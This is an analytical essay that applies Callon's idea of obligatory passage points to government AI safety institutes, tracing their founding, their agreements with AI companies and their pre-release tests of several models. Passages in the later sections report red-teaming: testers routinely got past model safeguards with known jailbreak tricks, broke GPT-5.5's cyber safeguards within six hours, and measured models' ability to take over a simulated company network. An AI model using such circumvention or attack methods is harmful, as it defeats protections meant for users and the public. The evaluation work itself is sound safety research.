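# Government AI safety institutes as obligatory passage points for defining AI risk

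## What an obligatory passage point is, and what the institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced AI models, usually without the power to regulate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since set up their own. The institutes test frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. They also write guidelines and testing tools for others. Nobody can test for everything, so an institute's choice of tests in effect determines which dangers get measured and which remain a matter of opinion.

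An obligatory passage point is an actor or programme that others must go through to reach their own goals. The term comes from the sociology of science, and it is useful to try applying it to the institutes because most of them have little formal power. If companies and other governments do go through them, something other than law must be making them do so.

The French sociologist Michel Callon developed the idea in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), using a case about shellfish. The rest of the vocabulary also comes from this case, in which the people who tried to make themselves indispensable failed.

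### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

By the early 1970s, starfish, a run of hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, in Brittany, France. The stock in St Brieuc Bay was declining more slowly. It had fewer predators, and the boats stayed ashore for half the year because customers preferred scallops with their coral (the roe), which the bay's scallops lose in spring and summer. In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss whether scallops could be cultivated. Three marine researchers had seen it done in Japan, where growers hung collectors in the sea. Larvae attached themselves to the collectors and grew there out of reach of predators, and the growers then scattered the young shellfish on the seabed to harvest two or three years later.

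Nobody knew whether the larvae of the French species, *Pecten maximus*, anchor themselves in the same way as those of the Japanese species. The fishermen had only ever seen adult scallops, in their dredges.

Callon divides what followed into four moments, which overlap in practice. Together they make up translation, the process by which one actor redefines what others want and comes to speak for them.

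The first moment is problematisation: defining a problem so that one's own programme appears to be the necessary route to solving it. In their reports, the researchers asked a question about larvae and described everyone it concerned. They described the fishermen as greedy in the short run but aware of their long-run interest in a full bay, and their scientific colleagues as knowing nothing about the early life of scallops and wishing to know more. The scallops, in this account, "wanted" to survive. Each party faced an obstacle it could not overcome alone, and overcoming it depended on the same question: does *Pecten maximus* anchor? That question, with the research programme attached to it, was the obligatory passage point. At this stage it existed only on paper, and any of the parties could still turn out to want something else.

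The next step is interessement, Callon's name for the devices that hold others in the roles proposed for them and weaken their other ties. He traces the word to the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between. If A wants B as an ally, A puts something between B and whoever else has a claim on B. For the scallop larvae, the device was a line of fine-netted bags hung in the bay, which protected them from starfish, currents and dredges. The researchers used talk and documents to interest people. They showed the fishermen's representatives graphs of the falling stock and the spectacular results from Japan, and they told colleagues at conferences that there was no literature on scallops.

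Enrolment is the bargaining through which others accept those roles, and here the larvae were the hardest to enrol. Four of the six lines worked properly for a time. Larvae anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tide was weakest, and in greater numbers within five metres of the bottom. Collectors made of straw or broom packed too tightly for water to circulate, which slowed growth. The numbers never reached Japanese levels, so the researchers had to negotiate with their scientific colleagues over how many anchored larvae are enough to say that the species anchors. The colleagues accepted the figures on condition that the researchers credit earlier work that had more or less predicted the result. The researchers did not have to bargain with the fishermen, whose representatives watched like "amused spectators", in Callon's phrase, and consented in advance.

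Mobilisation, the last of the four, means making a few spokespersons or results stand for a much larger group. About a hundred larvae in nets stood for all the scallops of the bay, a few delegates stood for the fishermen, and the colleagues who came to conferences stood for science. Callon compares counting the anchored larvae to counting votes. The researchers turned the larvae into numbers and then into curves. In November 1974 they could speak for all three populations in a room at Brest, with few members of any of them present.

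In later years the researchers' collectors stayed empty, which they blamed on water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. The scallops that had grown from the first larvae lay in a protected area behind a concrete belt until a crowd of fishermen dredged them up one Christmas Eve. Callon calls both events dissidence, meaning that those represented, human or not, refused to behave as their spokesperson said they would. The researchers' colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations that paid for the work grew sceptical. Callon had earlier called anchorage an obligatory passage point, but now he asks, "Is anchorage an obligatory passage point?" His account ends as the researchers set about changing their equipment and educating the fishermen.

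The term therefore names a status that somebody claims and others may or may not grant. This is the paper's most useful point for anyone studying a government institute, because the institute's founding documents will always describe it as central. The researchers failed both with the fishermen, who had agreed without any negotiation, and with the scallops, with which they had bargained longest and hardest, so the case does not show that consent is worth less when it is easily given.

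Callon and the British sociologist John Law later used the same term for the managers of a British military aircraft project, who stood between the government and the aerospace engineers. Callon and Law found that when a project fails to impose itself in that position, it loses its hold on money and political support, and outsiders start to deal directly with the people it was supposed to manage. A project office can be bypassed in this way while it is still open.

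### Three rules for the observer

Callon sets three rules for anyone who tells such a story. One of them, agnosticism, requires the observer to take no side in the actors' disputes, whether about nature or society, and not to decide who the actors are or what they want while they are still negotiating it. In a study of AI testing, the observer would not decide at the outset what the real risk of AI is, or what a company "really" wants from a safety test.

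Generalised symmetry requires one vocabulary for technical and social matters alike, so Callon writes that larvae "negotiate" and "refuse". These verbs should sound odd when applied to larvae. He calls his vocabulary no more and no less valid than another, but insists on keeping the same one when the story moves from the seabed to the conference room.

Under free association, the observer assumes no boundary between the natural and the social, and follows whatever links the actors make. A minister, a contract, a piece of testing software and an AI model can then all belong to one account. English-speaking readers have often missed how far this goes. *Networks*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, explains that they took "actor" to mean an individual agent and "network" to mean a social network, whereas in the original sense an actor may be a drug molecule, whose properties change between the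 laboratory, the tablet and the patient's body. Latour (1999), looking back on the approach he had built with Callon, was ready to give up the word "network". It had once meant a series of transformations, but with the internet people had come to take it to mean the instant transport of information without any change; "translation" has kept its meaning better.

Callon's agnosticism suits a history of how the institutes came to matter, but it is much less help in deciding whether they should. Anyone who asks whether a given test measures what its designers say it measures has already abandoned agnosticism. That person can still use Callon's vocabulary but cannot claim his neutrality.

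### Objections to the method

The best-known complaint about actor-network accounts is that they describe an order "biased toward the point of view of the victors (or the management)". Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist of science, reports this charge in *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), a collection that Law edited, and largely shares it. She criticises Bruno Latour's account of Louis Pasteur, which presents him as a kind of executive who shows a different face to farmers, statisticians and public health officials and binds them all into his empire. The account credits Pasteur alone, though secretaries, wives and technicians did much of the work.

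Star uses her experience at McDonald's to illustrate the point about standards. She ordered a hamburger without onions and waited forty-five minutes while everyone around her ate. On a later visit she took the standard burger and an extra plastic knife, and scraped the onions off. The system was stable and fast for most people, but its stability required small, private, unrecorded work from her. She argues that every enrolment also leaves some people un-enrolled and damages the world they lived in. She would therefore ask who benefits (*cui bono?*) before admiring how cleverly the network holds together.

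Latour's reply, as Star reports it, is that treating people and things alike in analysis does not mean ignoring real differences in access or experience. Callon might add that the researchers he follows in the scallop paper fail. Neither answer fully addresses Star's question. Callon describes the failure from the researchers' side. He treats the fishermen first as interchangeable units and later as a horde, and a reader learns little about what they thought of the scheme. A study of AI institutes that started from the institutes' own papers would almost automatically repeat this omission, covering companies, agreements and test results but missing people whose worries never became a test. Star treats her question as a correction that can be added to the method, though. She says that feminist analysis starts from the experience of the non-user and actor-network theory from the building of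 the empire, but that both conclude things might have been otherwise, and she proposes joining the two.

Two other sociologists, Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, objected to treating the scallops as actors. A sociologist has no independent way to find out what larvae do, so one who gives them a part in the story has to take the biologists' word for it, which brings back the old deference to scientific fact. Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied that their critics had trapped themselves by letting society explain everything and nature nothing, and that their own approach was the only way out. Whoever was right, the worry also applies to AI. Ministers and the public learn what a model can do mostly from somebody's test report, and calling the model an "actor" does nothing to check that report.

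A third criticism is political. *What has become of critique* argues that actor-network theory overstated how fluid social structures are and abandoned criticism too hastily in favour of neutral description, which leaves it badly equipped for a period of persistent and growing concentrations of power. The usual defence is that the approach treats large, powerful actors as something to explain. Callon and Latour's 1981 paper was about how an actor comes to be big, and Callon ends the scallop study by saying that translation produces "a situation in which certain entities control others". This defence is fair, but explaining how control comes about doesn't establish whether it is just, so that judgement has to come from elsewhere.

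A rival account may fit some cases better. Star and James Griesemer studied the founding decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where a director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers cooperated while caring about different things. *Boundary Objects*, a short summary of their work, reports that they explained this cooperation by things that several groups can share without agreeing on what they are for. On this account, no one group has to be the point that all the others pass through. A list of AI dangers could work the same way, with a company reading it as a guide to product safety and a defence ministry reading it as a guide to its enemies. Anyone who claims that an institute is an obligatory passage point should be able to show why it is more than one of many users of such a list.

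### The institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the standard description, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave. All three are part of government, have technical staff and a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and lack regulatory powers. Their work covers research, standards and cooperation with other governments and with industry. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are central to all of this work. By 2024 the British institute was testing whether models could assist cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, or could act on their own in ways hard for people to control. It was also testing how easily users could get past the models' safeguards.

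The model began in Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. Both leading institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names as their governments' priorities changed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (abbreviated UK AISI under both names). The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* notes that it stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It changed its name again in autumn 2026, after a presidential order.

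| Jurisdiction | Present name | Parent body | Founded | Budget | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30 | None |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | November 2023 | $10m a year | None; voluntary agreements |
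| EU | AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | 2024 | €46.5m to set up | Enforces the EU AI Act |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Unclear | None |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2022; named as the country's institute in 2024 | S$50m to set up | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Announced 2024 | C$50m over five years | None |
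| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Announced January 2025 | – | None |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | – | None |

The EU, Singaporean and Canadian budgets are 2024 figures from the comparison in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the European think tank CFG. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030. Its parent department, DSIT, now plans to give it £240 million for the four years from 2026/27, a figure also reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The American budget is still $10 million, about one-eighth of what Britain spends, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although most of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

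The institutes differ considerably from one another. The EU AI Office stands apart because it regulates, and CFG headed a section with the claim that it is not an AI safety institute. The European Commission designed it to carry out the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties later, when the international network of institutes took shape. Singapore gave a new role to a centre it already had. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and would draw on evaluations from elsewhere, which puts it, in the words of Araujo and colleagues, "downstream" of London and Washington. Australia joined the network in 2024 but did not announce its own institute until the following year. In Callon's terms, several of these bodies look more like enrolled allies than passage points, and most of the evidence about whether anyone must go through an institute concerns the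 British and American ones.

The American centre comes close to claiming that it is an obligatory passage point. On its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST promises that the centre "will serve as industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and collaborative research. The Department of Commerce used nearly the same words in June 2025. This is a clear example of problematisation, and like the claims in the researchers' reports from Brittany, it remains unsettled until somebody tests it.

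### Obligatory for release, or obligatory for vocabulary

Testing whether the institutes are obligatory passage points requires a distinction that this report introduces, since neither Callon nor the literature on the institutes draws it. An institute may be obligatory for release, meaning that a company cannot put a model on the market without going through it. Or it may be obligatory for vocabulary, meaning that people who want an audience when they discuss the risks of AI have to use its categories. A body can be obligatory in one sense without being obligatory in the other. For example, companies might be free to release models without consulting an institute, even though every company's safety policy follows that institute's list of dangers. A regulator with the power to stop a launch might be enforcing categories that it took entirely from someone else.

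For release, the plainest sign of an obligatory passage point is what happens to a company that skips the test. It may face a fine, a closed market, a lost government contract, an unfriendly newspaper story, or nothing. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies gave institutes access partly because governments might otherwise have turned to stronger enforcement. The strength of that pressure depends on how seriously companies take the threat in a given year. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an American order of June 2026 that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Such a request can make testing customary, but whether testing becomes obligatory depends on what happens to the first company that declines.

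Timing is a second sign, and an easier one to observe. If companies delay launches because a test is unfinished, or change a safeguard because of what testers found, then they do have to go through the institute to reach the market, but not if tests regularly finish after the launch. Another sign is whether companies have substitutes for the institute. Some AI companies told CFG's researchers that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, and "chosen" implies that they had alternatives. If a company can take its model to another government's testers, or to an outside evaluator (a non-governmental organisation that tests models), the institute is not an obligatory passage point for that company, however often the company uses it.

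An institute influences the vocabulary of AI risk when others reuse its terms without being required to, such as companies in their safety policies, legislators in their definitions and foreign institutes in their test plans. Testing tools also spread an institute's categories. The British institute's framework, Inspect, is freely available and makes some kinds of test easier to run than others. In Washington, the centre has a NIST draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task, out for public comment until February 2027. If companies and critics start to argue about how much uplift is too much, the draft will have influenced how they discuss AI risk, even if it binds none of them.

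The difficulty of using other terms also matters. Star observes that once arrangements are standard in a community, creating an alternative "may be expensive or impossible". In an example she borrows from Callon, red was an arbitrary choice for "stop", but nobody could change it now. People whose concern about AI is not on the list are in the position of the customer with the onions. They can raise the concern and wait, or reshape it to fit the existing tests.

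Lastly, categories may outlive the circumstances that produced them. In 2023 the governments at Bletchley singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as domains of special concern. Three years later, after a change of president and two changes to the American centre's name, its NIST page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it will focus on. This persistence shows only that the list is hard to avoid. For an institute to be the passage point, others must be getting the list from it rather than from the institute's own sources.

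The latest name change is a small test of this. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that an order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, and that technology leaders signed a separate "SI" accord. Federal agencies must now write "SI", and the centre's page already does, but nobody else has to.

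## How institutes, AI companies and outside evaluators came to depend on one another

When Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023, its parent department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. By September the team had grown, and it used its first progress report to explain publicly why it was needed. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that models that write better software could make cyber-attacks easier, and that models that understand more biology could raise biological threats. It wanted a neutral party to measure these abilities because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

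### A problem that state testing could solve

This argument is problematisation in Callon's sense, but it lacks a reason why the neutral tester should be the state. A university department or a non-profit could also do the testing, and one of the taskforce's new partners was a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, the UK government published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It describes each of the other parties as having an aim and an obstacle, much as the researchers in Brittany had described theirs. Companies test their own models, but to no common standard, and nobody outside can verify the results. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell each other. Governments want to regulate AI well but do not understand it well enough. Academics and civil society groups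 want to take part but too often lack access to the most advanced systems. In every case the solution depends on the new institute, which would examine the models, pass information between the parties and bring researchers together.

For most of these roles the state was merely a convenient choice, but ministers argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. A non-profit can hire good biologists but can't give them access to classified files. This part of the claim has lasted best, and companies now repeat it.

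Ministers also chose to treat AI risk as a problem of missing knowledge. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, a task suited to testers. The ministers' foreword also mentions the worry that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, but testing models does little to address that.

The government admitted a weakness in the plan: the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the companies owned. The institute had no legal means of getting hold of an unreleased model, whereas the researchers in Brittany could hang their nets in the bay themselves. The institute also would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

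At first the companies seemed glad to help. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes warm statements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Inflection, and from senior figures at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The statements don't specify which models each company would hand over, or how long before release.

### Access, staff, money and software

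The first device of interessement was a promise by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to give the taskforce their models before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, secured it, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The promise was personal and political, and it did not pass automatically to the institute that succeeded the taskforce. In November 2023 the government still wrote that it "will seek" the same access for the institute.

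Recruitment did more to bind the two sides. The taskforce's early researchers had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, among other places. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second progress report that Jade Leung was joining from OpenAI. Hogarth (2024) announced in his third report, *AI Safety Institute*, that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team at Google DeepMind, would be a research director. Leung became chief technology officer that spring, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, which also announced an office in San Francisco. The institute now has over 100 technical staff. On its home page UK AISI advertises its senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with "priority access to top models", as reasons to apply. Access to models attracts good researchers, whose presence gives companies more reason to share their models.

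People who change employers also bring habits of thought, including a sense of which dangers are serious and what a proper test looks like. The department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy applied to the taskforce's appointments, but it covers money and later jobs and can hardly cover habits of thought. Recruits from companies did not always stay long in Washington. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, had to leave as director of the US centre after four days in 2026, but gives no reason.

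Britain also offered computing power. The taskforce wanted its researchers to have the same resources as those at a leading company, and the institute got priority on a network of supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, on which the government was spending £300 million. The institute later funded outside work as well. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists awards of up to £200,000 for research on making society more resilient to AI, and a bounty for new tests. In February 2026 it lists a first round of 60 projects on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), for which the institute and its partners had raised £27 million.

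Unlike a grant, Inspect, the institute's testing software, doesn't require an application. The institute released it free in the spring of 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Later it published tools for running AI agents in sealed environments and for reading the long transcripts they produce. A university group that writes a test in Inspect can pass it to the institute, or to another government, without rewriting it, so the software becomes a little more useful with each new user.

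Most of what Britain offered its allies did nothing to weaken their other ties, unlike the nets in St Brieuc Bay, which also kept starfish away from the scallops. A group that uses Inspect can also use a rival's software, and a company that lends a model to the British institute can lend it to anyone else. Employment is the one clear exception, because someone hired from OpenAI as a full-time civil servant no longer works for the company.

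### Agreements with companies and evaluators

Outside evaluators were probably the easiest to enrol, as some had done similar work for the companies. ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of a coding model while working at OpenAI, led the security firm Trail of Bits' collaboration with the taskforce. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the taskforce on secondment to design tests of social effects. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine such partners, and by February 2024 there were 22, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The taskforce named its first partners and their subjects but did not publish any sums of money. After the state enrolled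 them, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also continued to test models directly for companies.

The companies made written commitments later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to write and publish its own framework setting out when it would judge a model's risks intolerable. That September, UK AISI invited companies and researchers to a closed conference it was hosting to speed up the writing of these frameworks.

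On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to send the companies suggestions for making the models safer. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

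The companies may have signed partly because the memoranda added little, in principle, to what they had already agreed to. They had joined a consortium run by the American institute and made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The timing may also have mattered. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reports that California's legislators were about to vote, perhaps that same week, on a bill to regulate AI broadly. The timing doesn't prove the companies' motives, but a company that already works with a federal tester can cite that work when a state proposes its own rules.

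On 5 May 2026 the US centre, by then called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also announced that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which were with OpenAI and Anthropic, to match the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. A spokesperson confirmed the "updated MOUs" to Axios. The government has not published the terms, but NIST's announcement describes some of how the testing works. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. Testing can take place in classified settings. Experts from other agencies take part through a taskforce called TRAINS, which draws on the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others,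 according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

NIST said that more than 40 evaluations had been completed so far, some of them on unreleased models. The figure shows that the arrangement is in regular use, but little else can be concluded from it because NIST did not list the models or say how many tests came before release. UK AISI's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on tests of over 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The two numbers do not show which institute did more, because NIST's is a count of evaluations and UK AISI's is a count of models, and a single model can go through several evaluations.

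Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes on the same day, and its account is the fullest from a company. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company argues that tests for national security risks need expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. The British government made nearly the same claim in 2023. In return, Microsoft offers its experience of running AI at scale. It will develop test methods and datasets with NIST, and will also work with UK AISI to study how chatbots behave in sensitive conversations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* calls the relationship a "two-way collaboration", a term inspectorates do not usually use for their relationships with the firms they inspect.

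The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements. One of its senior vice presidents told Nextgov/FCW (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*) that the centre was "the right institutional home" for doing this work on a voluntary basis, and that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models. One benefit to companies may therefore be a single federal counterpart that cannot fine them.

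How much each party depends on the others can be judged by what it could have got elsewhere:

| Party | What it gave | What it received | What it could get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The British and American institutes | Test results before release, computing power, sensitive knowledge | Unreleased models, some without safeguards; staff with company experience | Models already on the market |
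| AI companies | Early access and technical help | Tests that draw on sensitive knowledge, suggestions for fixes, an outside result to cite | Tests by METR and others, without the sensitive knowledge |
| Outside evaluators | Methods and experienced testers | Official standing and, in some cases, money | Work directly for companies |

The last column favours the companies, but it omits an advantage the institutes have. An institute that receives models from several rival companies can run the same test on all of them before release, which no company can do with its competitors' unreleased models.

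### Speaking for a wider group

A test result from the British institute matters more if other governments treat it as their own. Britain formed partnerships with the United States and Singapore on the day the institute opened, and with France's Inria research institute in February 2024. In April the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. At Seoul in May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

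The members then ran joint tests, including one in July 2025 that examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. By February 2026 the network had dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its title and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met again in Seoul in July. The new name covers members that never had an institute and requires less agreement among them. Governments can share a testing method even if one worries about losing control of AI and another about falling behind China. Such a method looks more like one of Star and Griesemer's boundary objects, which several groups use for different purposes, than like an obligatory passage point in London.

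The International AI Safety Report fits Callon's idea of mobilisation better. The governments present at Bletchley agreed to commission a summary of the science on advanced AI. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sat on the taskforce's advisory board, to chair the writing, and had the institute provide the secretariat. The report would contain no new research or policy recommendations, and a panel of government representatives would advise on it. The interim version came out in May 2024. A minister who quotes the report can speak for "the science" without having read the studies, much as the researchers at Brest could speak for the scallops.

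The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) represents a slightly wider group than the institutes' own circle. Its acknowledged reviewers include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Centre for Technology Studies and Mozilla, as well as RAND, one of the taskforce's first partners. But these reviewers commented on a draft written by others, and may disagree with the published text.

### From access to publication: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

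In October 2024 Anthropic was about to release an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the two governments documented their test of it unusually well.

UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June and shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from the time, inferred from Anthropic's account that the testers had only the shallowest kind of access, and warned that users with more time might later find dangerous abilities the testers had missed. Both institutes tested the upgraded model, which came out less than eight weeks after the US institute's memorandum with Anthropic.

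They divided the work into biology, cyber-attack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards, and each institute ran its own tests. According to the technical report by US AISI (as the American centre was then called) and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran trial versions on a small development set of tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted the instructions and the test environment and ran the full set. At the final review they still found and corrected a few bugs in the tasks.

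Many tests treated the model as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command inside a sealed virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. The testers also ran three models that were already public on the same tasks for comparison. If a new model does only slightly better than one that people have used for months, the older model's history gives some idea of what to expect.

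Here are the main results, from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, their public summary:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% |
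| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The first row compares 13 solved challenges with 14. The institutes reported a standard error with each average, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40 tasks, the standard error is just over seven percentage points, so a difference of one task, or 2.5 points, is too small to be meaningful.

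The American institute tested the model on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and the model mostly scored well below human experts. When the institute gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. Both institutes routinely got past the model's safeguards with known tricks for making a model answer requests it should refuse.

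The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October, and published a summary on 19 November. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The summary lists no changes that Anthropic made in response to the findings. A test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and covered three of the four subjects, omitting safeguards.

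### Two tests from 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, and gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. UK AISI had early access and published its results without the Americans within about two weeks of the announcement. The results covered only cyber-attack skills.

The tests had changed along with the models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control and a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps.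 *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts about a month later.

The institutes' publications also addressed a new audience. In 2024 the institutes asked the scientific community for feedback, and in 2026 UK AISI told ordinary organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the institute as an independent check on whether the model was really a step change, a role it could fill because it had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023.

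As in 2024, the institute contributed evidence but the company made the decision. According to the system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model), Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", for tests in four areas of risk and used the results in its overall assessment. But Anthropic attributes its decision to restrict the release to the findings of its own testing.

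The second test was of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which mentions no agreement with Moonshot. The model averaged 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, whereas they had tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off.

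Once a model is publicly available, an institute can test it without the developer's consent. The agreements let the institute start testing before release and examine the model more closely. Both are useful, but a company can withdraw them.

### The same history with the companies first

This account has so far started with governments, mostly because their founding papers read like Callon's first moment, problematisation. The companies' own documents support a different account of nearly the same facts.

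By the summer of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had models whose abilities they did not fully know, and they had already brought in ARC Evals to test some of them before release. A company's own word about safety does not satisfy legislators or customers for long, so they needed credible outsiders. Seven leading companies promised the White House that year to put safety first and share information, and NIST later described its evaluations as building on those promises. When Britain opened its institute, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called government capacity to measure AI models "critical" to managing the risks. On this account, the companies defined the problem as one of measurement, offered access to keep governments in the role of measurer, and enrolled two institutes that had no power to stop them.

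Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* fits this version well. It presents the 2024 joint test as part of the company's "continued effort to partner with external experts" and mentions METR in the next sentence. The two governments appear as outside experts chosen by the company. By June 2026 the relationship had become routine. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it ran most evaluations itself and engages outside evaluators under its own compliance framework. UK AISI's findings on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning take up one sub-section of the card, which is more than 300 pages long.

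If the analysis starts with the companies, the obligatory passage point becomes access to the model, since a government that wants to know what an unreleased system can do has to go through its developer. The evaluators whom the taskforce presented as its partners had already worked with the companies. Staff who move from OpenAI to Whitehall look more like people who bring the companies' view of the problem into government than like talent the state has won. Mobilisation takes place in the system card, where the company cites government results alongside its own to support its conclusion.

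Neither account is complete. The company-first account does not easily explain the spring of 2026, when the American government rewrote the terms of two existing agreements to suit a new president's plan and both companies stayed. It also explains little about the role of sensitive knowledge, which Microsoft says it cannot supply for itself. Institutes also affect products. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies use UK AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The institute's testers needed six hours to find a method that defeated the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request they tried, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times.

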